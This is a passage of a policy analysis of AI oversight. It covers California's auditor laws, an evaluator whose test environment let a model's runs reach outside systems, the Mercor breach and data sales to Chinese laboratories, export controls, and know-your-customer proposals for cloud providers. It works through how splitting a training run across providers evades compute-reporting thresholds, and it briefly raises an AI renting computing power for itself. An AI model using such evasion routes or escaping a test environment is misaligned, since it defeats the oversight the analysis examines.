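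The sanctions are mild. After receiving a report of a violation, the agency may investigate and obtain information. It can then remove the auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The Act provides for these steps only when the auditor is registered, and it has no specific provision for a firm that ignores the registry altogether. It also sets no fine of its own. The agency's power falls short of supervisory authority because its express power to investigate depends on a complaint.

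SB 813 is voluntary, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it that way too. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law calls this recognition "designation", but auditors apply for it, and it does not depend on how many developers rely on them.

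The agency must consider whether applicants are free from the control of the companies they assess. A recognised organisation may charge market rates, but it may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. It must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending recognition, which must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and "lapses in cybersecurity". That last ground could easily apply to a firm whose test environment was open to the internet. But developers don't have to hire a recognised organisation, so a firm that lost its recognition could keep testing models.

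Irregular would probably not have to register under AB 1405 for the work that went wrong. It fits the Act's definition of an AI auditor, which includes any firm that assesses a model for someone else. But the ban on unregistered work applies only to covered audits, and a capture-the-flag test measures how well a model can hack, not whether a developer's controls comply with California law. Such tests are arguably part of the risk assessment that a developer promises in its safety framework, and therefore necessary for compliance. Even then, Irregular would be carrying out part of that process rather than auditing it, and the rule against assessing its own work might stop it from auditing the same process later.

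Recognition under SB 813 seems more open to a firm like Irregular. The definition refers to auditors that conduct covered audits, but under another provision an organisation does not have to audit legal compliance to register. These provisions are hard to reconcile, and the agency will have to decide how to apply them. An earlier draft was clearer. Its definition of a covered audit also included assessments "in accordance with an advanced safety standard", according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, which might have covered tests of dangerous capabilities. The enacted definition omits these assessments.

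Neither law requires an evaluator to tell the state or its other customers about an escape from its test environment. Even if both laws had been in full effect in 2026, Irregular would still have been free to decide whom to tell after 27 July.

### Evaluators and the companies that pay them

Evaluators depend on developers for both money and access to the models they test. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that embarrasses one of them may find it hard to replace the lost business. Developers usually control the evidence as well. Anthropic entered talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about reviewing its three cases. The plan was for METR to see all the transcripts, which requires Anthropic's permission.

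This dependence may have affected how Irregular handled disclosure. Irregular says it timed its August account to follow public comments from all relevant customers, out of respect for their own processes, but Google's confirmation came weeks later. In the same account, Irregular also says the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which is closer to what happened. Contractors normally let their clients speak first, but here the one company able to describe the whole problem waited while individual developers described their parts of it.

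California's independence rules are meant to keep auditors from going easy on clients. They do little to prevent delays in disclosing failures, because an auditor could follow every rule and still keep quiet about a failure for as long as its customers wanted.

### What a contract could fix

Better contracts could solve some of this without a new regulator. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that testing contracts, which cover the individual job, should also cover the equipment used for it. It proposes that an evaluator keep a dated record of every run, showing the version of the test environment, its actual internet access, the permitted targets and the model's settings. An evaluator that found a serious defect in the environment would have to notify every customer whose tests had used it, even if the defect was found in another customer's test. Customers could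 also require the evaluator to check their past runs against the faulty setup.

With such terms, Irregular might have known on 27 July which customers to call and which runs to examine. Frontier developers can also demand such terms more easily from an evaluator than from a cloud provider, because an evaluator needs its few large customers at least as much as they need it.

But the clauses take effect only once someone finds a defect, so they would not have revealed the fault any earlier. They also protect only the parties to the contract. A company attacked by a stray model has no contract with Irregular and would still depend on the developer or the evaluator to notify it. A regulator would learn nothing unless one of them chose to report.

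### The risk of driving evaluators away

Regulation could shrink an already small field. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (August 2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered all of that estimate and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a young testing company or a non-profit. The Act also gives accountants an advantage by treating them as meeting its main independence and reporting requirements if they follow their own professional standards.

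The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as "premature", Citizen Portal reports. Its representative argued that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without clear standards would lead to uneven or doubtful audits and breed distrust. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition replied that business could not function without audited financial statements and that registered AI auditors could provide similar confidence. The Chamber's concern about quality is a good one, because a registry mostly records what auditors say about themselves. The objection is weaker when applied to reporting failures, because people don't need an agreed method for testing models to tell that an environment meant to be sealed was open to the internet.

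Fear of punishment could also make evaluators less candid. Anthropic voluntarily reviewed its records and published what it found, in what it called a "blameless postmortem" spirit. An evaluator that expected a fine for every mistake might keep less detailed records or search less thoroughly for old problems. Developers might also move more testing in-house, where outsiders would see less of it.

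A light rule could avoid most of this by requiring an evaluator to report only that a test had reached outside systems, when it happened and which customers had used the same setup. The report could go to a regulator in confidence, and a firm that reported promptly could be exempt from penalties for the original mistake. Irregular had to gather most of this information for its own investigation, so reporting it would take little extra work. The rule would matter more for an evaluator that was less willing to cooperate, or whose customers wanted the incident kept quiet.

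Routine inspection is harder to justify from this one case. Anthropic says carefully checking the internet connections before the tests, and monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have examined the records more thoroughly. A regulator could require developers to check the connections before a test even if it had no authority over Irregular.

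## Training-data suppliers: the Mercor breach and sales to Chinese laboratories

Irregular tested models that developers had already trained, while training-data suppliers work on the tasks and grading rules from which models learn. In March 2026, a breach at one supplier, Mercor, put some of this material at risk. Later that year, journalists reported that Mercor and other American suppliers also sold to Chinese AI laboratories. The breach was a familiar kind of security failure, but the sales involved no such failure and no proven violation of the law. A regulator would therefore need quite different powers to stop the sales.

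### How a training environment works

These firms' main products include reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives scores. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The supplier builds a working copy of PowerPoint for the model to operate, then adds tasks, which might include turning a spreadsheet of quarterly sales into a five-slide deck. Consultants and designers help write a rubric, a grading guide that could award points for correct totals, readable text and a suitable chart.

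The model attempts each task many times. The training process scores each attempt against the rubric and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The decks are bad at first and improve as training continues. For coding, suppliers buy companies' old software projects, including the bugs and the engineers' fixes. The model gets the code from before a fix and has to work out the fix itself.

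A fairly small set of tasks can measurably improve a model. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a guide in which Mercor reported using 1,928 tasks to train a version of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved on its first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor was advertising its own product, so this result should be treated with some caution.

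A supplier learns more about its customer from building an environment than from the order alone. The rubric shows what the developer counts as good work, and the rounds of correction show which tasks were too easy, too hard or badly graded. A supplier with several large customers may therefore know more about their training plans than they would tell one another. According to ChinaTalk, American developers may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product. Even after an exclusive sale, the supplier's staff remember what went wrong and can avoid it when they build something similar for a competitor. Surge AI, another large supplier, advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work."

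### The breach at Mercor

Mercor used LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call models from many AI companies through a single interface. In March 2026 attackers published versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and access keys. These versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but they reached many companies whose systems download new versions of a library automatically. Mercor confirmed at the end of the month that it was among those affected.

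The attackers claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, but that figure remains unconfirmed. It is also unclear how much of the data, if any, would reveal customers' training methods rather than personal records of the people Mercor recruits. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and contractors sued over the exposure of their personal information.

LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications with the help of Delve, a compliance start-up accused of making customers look more compliant than they were. Delve denied this, and LiteLLM said it would get certified again through another company. The dispute is a reason for caution about having developers rely on suppliers' certificates, since the certificates in doubt here belonged to a supplier's supplier. Even a sound certificate would not have guaranteed that the package was safe from tampering. Mercor could have reduced its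 exposure more directly by waiting a few days before installing new versions.

No regulator appears to have publicly taken action against Mercor over the breach. The laws most likely to apply protect personal data. California, for example, requires a company to notify residents when an unauthorised person acquires certain sensitive information about them, and to send the Attorney General a copy if the notice goes to more than 500 of them. European data protection law, where it applies, generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities. The FTC could also act if Mercor made false promises about its security.

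None of these laws helps much with the other material Mercor held. A grading rubric written for Meta is not personal information, so Mercor could lose it without having to notify a regulator. Trade-secret law lets the owner of a stolen rubric sue, but doesn't require the supplier to report the theft. The frontier AI laws do not apply to Mercor. Its customers had to rely on their contracts, which are not public, and on what Mercor chose to tell them.

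It is less clear that a regulator needed to do more. If training methods leaked, the main losers were large AI developers, which can protect themselves better than most customers can. Meta's response suggests that a developer can drop a data supplier much more easily than it can leave its cloud provider's data centres. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the breach "cost it Meta", but also that less than four months later Mercor was in talks to double its valuation. Losing Meta evidently did not worry investors much, and perhaps it will not worry other suppliers either.

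The better argument for a direct duty on suppliers is that the breach exposed several rivals at once, and none had a right to know what had happened to the others' files. Unlike a developer's contract with Mercor, a duty to report serious breaches to one authority would have let that authority see the whole incident and compare Mercor's report with those of other companies that used LiteLLM.

### What American firms sell to Chinese laboratories

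Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes says Forbes got the figure secondhand, from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data-labelling services. ChinaTalk says that "a chunk" of the money pays for training environments, but no one has published a separate figure for them.

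In November ChinaTalk named nine companies. The type of work and the strength of the evidence varied from company to company, and the list does not show that all nine sold environments.

| Company | Reported business with Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|
| Mercor | Sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, according to data that ChinaTalk reviewed; Forbes put Chinese business at 2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |
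| Surge AI | Sold environments to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, according to SemiAnalysis and Forbes as cited by ChinaTalk |
| AfterQuery | Reportedly gets half of its $100 million annual recurring revenue from China |
| Turing, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | Named by ChinaTalk in connection with Chinese laboratories, on evidence of differing strength |

The firms have said little. Representative Michael McCaul raised the issue in August. King (2026) reports in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* that none of the four companies named at the time (Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing) answered the New York Post's requests for comment.

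Mercor did respond in early December, after a public quarrel among competitors. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, on the Russian business site RB.RU, reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such customers, said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His figure is lower than the one from Forbes, but the two may cover different periods. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say the company plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers.

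The dispute mixed several accusations that need different evidence. Mercor admits selling to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk says Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. A supplier may lawfully sell the same product to several customers if it kept the right to resell it. Giving one customer's confidential work to another would be much more serious, and no public evidence shows that Mercor did it.

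The critics also compete with Mercor. Micro1 hires doctors, lawyers and engineers to help train AI models and is valued at $4.1 billion, according to Chouhan in *From selling his father's shoes on eBay at 12*. Scale says it has long refused to sell data to Chinese laboratories and has turned down revenue as a result. Fenkell (2026) argues in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's website, that every data supplier to the US military should make the same commitment. The argument may well be sincere, but the commitment would cost Scale's competitors more than it would cost Scale.

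### Can existing law stop the sales?

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published in the online outlet Lawfare, Dagher (2026) argues that it can. He starts by observing that an AI model needs both chips and training data. Washington restricts sales of the best chips to China, but according to Dagher it completely ignores the American companies that build specialised data, even though developers can no longer get enough data by copying the internet. "Completely" was a little too strong, since McCaul had complained about the data sales nine days earlier, though his complaint had not led to any restriction.

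It is hard to find a legal power that covers these sales. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, lists three bodies of law that might apply to AI: the Export Administration Regulations, the separate rules for arms exports, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). He considers it unsettled how they apply in practice. The arms rules do not cover most of these sales, because a simulated office program is not a weapon or military technical data.

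The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, look more promising. They apply to goods, software and technology. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) finds it hard to say what the "export" is when someone abroad queries a model online, but thinks the regulations "have answers for" sending someone a dataset. A training environment usually reaches the customer as files, so it should be one of the easier cases. The copy of PowerPoint is software, and the tasks and rubric could count as technology if they are information necessary for developing another item, although that argument seems untested. A supplier that only recruits experts for a Chinese customer is harder to regulate this way, because the regulations mostly control items rather than services.

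A product can be covered by the regulations without needing a licence. Exporters normally classify their own products first, by comparing them with the government's control list, and can ask BIS for a formal ruling, so Mercor would begin by classifying its own environments. An environment that teaches a model to make slides probably matches nothing on the list, and most unlisted items can go to China without a licence. One that teaches a model to write attack code might match an entry, since the list already includes some technology for developing "intrusion software".

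BIS could add training environments to the list, but it recently removed a related item, model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule, effective 19 November 2026, which also tightened controls on advanced chips and on remote access to them. It would be strange to require a licence for the environments used to train a model but not for the resulting weights.

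BIS has a stronger power over sales to particular buyers. It keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and selling to many of them requires a licence even for items that would otherwise need none. Zhipu, the company behind Surge's reported customer Z.ai, is on this list, according to the November report on Chinese AI from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. If Surge delivered environments to a listed part of Zhipu, and if those environments count as software or technology under the regulations, Surge may have needed a licence. Nobody has publicly established either point, but BIS could investigate now without a new law. The same power would not cover sales to Alibaba or Moonshot unless BIS listed them too.

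Commerce can also impose licence requirements on a supplier by letter. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring licences before any foreign person could use two of its models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is BIS's power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a foreign military-intelligence user or use.

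A similar letter to Mercor or Surge might be easier to defend in one respect, because sending files abroad looks more like an ordinary export than giving someone access to a model does. But Commerce would still have to explain why slide-making tasks are essential to national security, or why a particular customer might pass them to military intelligence. Commerce might have some evidence for the second ground in Zhipu's case, because the committees' report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. That ground looks weak for a laboratory with no known military ties.

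Letters are also a poor way to regulate a whole trade. Each binds only the company that receives it, and ChinaTalk has already named nine companies. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the order to Anthropic came in an unpublished letter and never appeared in the Federal Register. A data supplier that had not received a letter might not know that its competitor's sales now needed a licence.

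IEEPA would allow broader action, because it lets the president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency. But it exempts "informational materials", and courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A supplier could argue that written tasks, rubrics and expert explanations are informational too, and might also raise a free-speech objection. Hoefer says the disputes over encryption in the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code, but some courts in those cases recognised source code as speech.

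So Dagher is right that the government can stop some sales without a new statute, by enforcing the Entity List or writing to a supplier about a risky customer. But an ordinary sale to an unlisted laboratory is probably lawful today, and stopping all such sales would require a new BIS rule, which someone would very likely challenge.

McCaul suggests using government contracts as leverage instead. He told the New York Post that companies should not get these contracts if they help a firm the Pentagon has designated as a Chinese military company. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covers a report by the advocacy group CASE that also discusses Surge's work for the US military, and notes that Tencent disputes its designation. A contract condition avoids having to classify datasets. It would have little effect on AfterQuery, though, if Chinese customers really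 provide half its revenue and the Pentagon provides much less.

### The case against controls

The evidence of harm is still thin. ChinaTalk warns that environments for biology or cybersecurity could have dangerous uses, but EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk's investigation did not establish that any of the reported sales were in those fields. ChinaTalk is also not entirely consistent about coding. It writes that suppliers of coding environments are helping Chinese models find and exploit security flaws but, according to EconoTimes, also cautions that coding work alone does not necessarily give a model those abilities. A rule that treated all coding tasks as cyberweapons would cover much of the industry.

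How much the sales help Chinese laboratories is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis believes that access to Surge's environments played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. The effect might be large because, according to ChinaTalk, a laboratory that buys only proven environments can avoid wasting scarce computing power on bad ones. ChinaTalk cites a study in which a model's practice attempts took up more than 70% of the time spent on this kind of training. This reasoning seems right, but the laboratory still has to run the attempts in the good environments, so the 70% figure is not an estimate of the saving. ChinaTalk also says that savings vary a lot.

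Data is also much harder to contain than chips, because a dataset can be copied in seconds. A Chinese laboratory that lost its American suppliers could hire experts itself or buy from a firm in another country. ChinaTalk describes dozens of suppliers, with new ones appearing all the time. A ban might therefore hurt American firms without delaying their Chinese customers for long. But this depends on how good the substitutes are. If Chinese laboratories really do spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year with American firms, they presumably get something they can't easily get at home.

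Controls on data sales would also do little about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The committees' report puts both practices under one finding, but data suppliers sell their product willingly, while the Chinese developers described in the foreword used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. According to the foreword, the committees asked Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash for documents. These three companies use Chinese models and are not data suppliers, so the inquiry was not mainly about data sales. According to Fenkell, the committees recommended that Congress examine these sales, not that it ban them.

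### Checking customers and reporting sales

Lawmakers could start with a lighter rule that requires suppliers to identify their customers and report certain orders. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, a December 2024 paper by Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, recommends know-your-customer rules for data vendors, which would require them to verify who their customers are, as banks do. Similar proposals exist for cloud providers. The paper also recommends mandatory reporting on datasets by vendors and developers, and better security for datasets.

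The paper came out more than a year before the Mercor breach, and its choice of suppliers as a place to intervene looks better now than it may have then. Suppliers already know most of the disputed facts about sales to China. With KYC and reporting duties, the government could have learned how much of the $500 million was spent on training environments, who bought them and whether any concerned biology or hacking. It would not have had to rely on what two entrepreneurs heard from Chinese executives. Reporting would also let the government keep seeing some of what Chinese laboratories are trying to teach their models, which it would lose under a ban.

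Deciding which orders to report is harder. A rule for cloud providers can set its threshold in computing power, but data has no comparable unit. Mercor's 1,928 tasks apparently improved a model a good deal, while a much larger set of bad tasks might do nothing. A trigger based on subject, such as biological design or software exploitation, would make more sense, but someone would have to define the subjects and update the definitions. Price could serve as a rough second trigger, since it at least reflects what the buyer thinks the data is worth.

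Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that people can easily copy data and can increasingly generate it by machine. These properties weaken KYC in particular. A supplier can verify its own customer but may never find out that the customer passed the files to someone else. The duty would also cover many small firms, and a five-person start-up might struggle with checks that a large supplier could easily add to its sales process.

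Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would not have prevented the attack on Mercor, and a central file of who had ordered which training data would itself attract thieves. Any reporting scheme would need to collect as little as possible. The regulator would probably need only the buyer's identity, the subject, the price and whether the supplier had sold the same product to anyone else. It would not need the tasks or rubrics.

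No country appears to have adopted KYC or reporting duties specifically for suppliers of AI training data. The rules that have come into force since the paper mostly concern developers, such as the EU's required summary of training content and a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish information about their training data. The closest American rule for sellers is a Justice Department programme that, since April 2025, has prohibited or restricted deals that would give China-linked buyers large amounts of sensitive personal data about Americans. For some of the deals it still allows, the company must check the other party and keep records. The programme could apply to a training set built from thousands of patients' medical records, but it would not apply to a simulated PowerPoint or to an environment that used invented companies and employees to teach a model to break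 into computers.

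## Proposals to make cloud providers check and report their AI customers

Computing power is easier to measure than training data, and cloud providers already record how much of it their customers use for billing. Researchers have proposed that providers use these records to spot customers who may be training the most powerful models, verify who they are, and report some of them to the government. The United States has tried several times to write parts of this proposal into law, but as of December 2026 it still seems to have no general rule of this kind.

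### A bank's rules for a cloud company

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme modelled on the know-your-customer rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run it. Fellside Compute, the fictional provider with an order from abroad for 20,000 advanced chips, can serve as an example of how it would work.

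Fellside would first estimate whether the order could take the customer past a threshold, which the government would set as a total number of computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and reviewing the number regularly. An order this large usually goes through a sales team, so before signing, Fellside would know roughly how much computing the customer wanted. If a customer bought computing in small amounts, Fellside would keep a running total, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

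The checks resemble those for opening a company bank account. Fellside would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also record the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. It would compare all this with government registries, and ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. These checks could also make it harder for an AI system to rent computing power for itself, a possibility that Egan and Heim raise in a footnote.

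Fellside would then keep records of the customers it accepted or refused, and watch for changes. For instance, a customer might say it only wanted to run an existing model, then use the chips in a way that looked like training.

Most customers would never be reported to the government. Fellside would report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile, which might include a place on the Entity List, close ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for much more computing than leading models normally need. A legitimate developer starting its next model could also make such a request, so officials would have to follow up on reports carefully.

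A report would not automatically stop the sale, but the government could order Fellside to pause or end service to a customer that broke the scheme's rules. Egan and Heim also recommend changing the export rules so that a company on the Entity List would need a licence to rent computing power above the threshold. If the customer abroad was not on the list but wouldn't explain its funding, Fellside would report it and might refuse service until the customer explained it.

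Egan and Heim expect enforcement to be difficult, because providers know much more about their machines than officials do. They recommend spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and substantial penalties. American banks, for example, mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

### What the meter shows

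The 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues proposes a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records and identifying customers, providers would protect the models on their machines, check what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. For example, if a developer claimed that it had used its chips to train several small models and so had no large run to report, the provider could check this against its own measurements.

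A cloud provider could identify a large training run without opening the customer's files, because such runs had a recognisable pattern in 2024. Tens of thousands of chips worked at a fairly constant rate and exchanged data with one another in regular ways, but sent little to the outside world. Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and learned that providers often collect this kind of information already, to keep their services running well.

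Automatic classification has worked well in research. One classifier that Heim and colleagues cite was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten types of model. But researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' workloads vary more. Even a 5% error rate could be too high, since a provider that classified 1,000 workloads would get about 50 wrong and might report some of those mistakes to a regulator. A customer could also disguise its training, although this would usually make it slower and more expensive.

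Training has also changed since then. A model practicing in a reinforcement-learning environment probably looks much like one answering users' requests, so a classifier that learned from older training runs might confuse the two. Heim and colleagues expected patterns to shift as methods changed, and recommended keeping the classifiers up to date.

A provider would need the customer's help to learn more than this. Some newer chips have a protected area that can confirm certain facts about a computation, such as which safety test the developer ran, while keeping the code and data secret. This technique, called confidential computing, could eventually let developers prove that they had followed a rule, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested it for that purpose.

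### How to stay below 10²⁶

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the run actually achieves (its utilisation), and the number of seconds. Suppose a company trains a model on 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a utilisation of 40% is plausible. The run then uses

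40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is 24% above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the American frontier AI laws. Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10²⁶ takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But by the same arithmetic, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold.

If the company rents all 40,000 chips from Fellside, Fellside's running total passes 10²⁶ on day 73. If it rents from several providers, each one sees only part of the run.

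| Providers | Chips at each | Operations at each | What each provider notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 1.24 × 10²⁶ | Both warnings, then the threshold |
| 2 | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | The 50% warning only |
| 3 | About 13,300 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Nothing |

If a customer splits a training run between two providers, neither sees it reach the threshold, even though the resulting model is the same. The order from abroad for 20,000 chips could be half of such a run, and Fellside would have no way to know.

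The table assumes that splitting a training run between two providers doesn't slow it down. In practice, chips at two companies would have to exchange a lot of data over slower connections. The customer could avoid this by using 40,000 chips at Fellside for 45 days, then moving the half-trained model to the second provider and finishing there. Heim and colleagues suggest measuring the rate of computing as well as the total, so that a customer with enough chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in a typical training period would stand out even if it left early. This would catch a customer that moves halfway through, but not one that rents 20,000 chips from each provider at the same time.

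What the provider counts also matters. Billing records show how many chips a customer rented but not how heavily the customer used them. If Fellside assumed that the chips always ran at top speed, 20,000 of them would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and exceed the threshold. A customer would then need four providers instead of two to stay below it. But Fellside would also have to check many customers whose real usage was well below the threshold.

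Banks had the same problem when they were required to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring, and Congress made it a crime. Compute providers could look for split runs by comparing customer lists, but sharing them with competitors could break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what providers may share, and a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Alternatively, every provider could report at half the threshold, and the government could add up the totals. This would catch the two-way split in the table but not the three-way one.

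Heim and colleagues also answer that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. A developer that wanted to hide a run of 10²⁷ operations would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips, and would probably attract attention. This is convincing for models far above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not for a model that needs only slightly more than that.

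### Attempts to make it law

The American attempts began as a response to foreign hackers renting American servers, rather than to AI. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), relies on the emergency law IEEPA.

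Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, cloud companies would have to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a very large AI model, initially one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also used a different law, the Defense Production Act, to require developers to report their own large training runs, and to require anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second to report its existence and location. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, so the 40,000-chip cluster in the example might not have reached it.

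Commerce tried to carry out both orders with a single proposed rule, announced on 29 January 2024 in BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The Secretary of Commerce could have exempted some providers and restricted customers from particular countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the Secretary would have decided which models counted.

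This proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme in some ways and narrower in others. Fellside would have had to verify the identity of a student abroad who rented one small server, but for an American start-up training a frontier model, it would only have had to confirm that the customer was American.

The rule now looks stalled. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reports. His own order on identity checks is still in force, and a March 2026 notice on the government's GovInfo site lists it among the measures against foreign hacking. But in April 2026, two years after public comments closed, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still gave the proposal's status as "processing consultation".

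California came closer to imposing a duty that covered American customers. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to operators of computing clusters above the same threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, record its business purpose and how it paid, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The bill would at first have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Operators would have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

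Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California passed a year later, also focused on large models but left out the duties on cluster operators.

Existing US KYC rules come from export control. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip sales to China if the recipient screens its remote users. A wider rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the wider rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would also address this gap.

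Under the November rule, a company that ships advanced chips to a foreign data centre must find out whether the centre's customers belong to companies based in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the exporter to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use if the data centre won't provide enough information.

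This rule deals with splitting better than the earlier proposals did, because it counts capacity across linked data centres. It also applies to much smaller customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But the checks concern who owns the customer and are meant to enforce a licence requirement. They don't give the government regular reports on who is training frontier models, and they seem not to cover chips that never leave the United States.

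It is less clear whether any other country has adopted a full KYC duty for AI computing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy use. Governments would learn something about the machines from these measures, but not who the customers are.

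### Privacy and cost

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to the Commerce proposal on privacy grounds in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. It objected that providers would have to keep foreign customers' payment details and log every time those customers used their accounts. It also argued that the AI reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud companies from giving the government subscriber information without a subpoena or similar legal process.

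Limiting the scheme to frontier customers, as Heim and colleagues propose, would avoid much of the conflict with privacy law, partly because European privacy law mainly protects people rather than companies. But Egan and Heim's list of information to collect includes the birth dates and home addresses of companies' directors and owners. The Stored Communications Act would also still apply, so Congress would probably have to write an exception.

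i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, proposed a lighter approach in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), arguing that providers should be able to rely on what customers certify about their own AI models. That would be cheap and would keep more information private, but the government would lose its independent check on what developers say.

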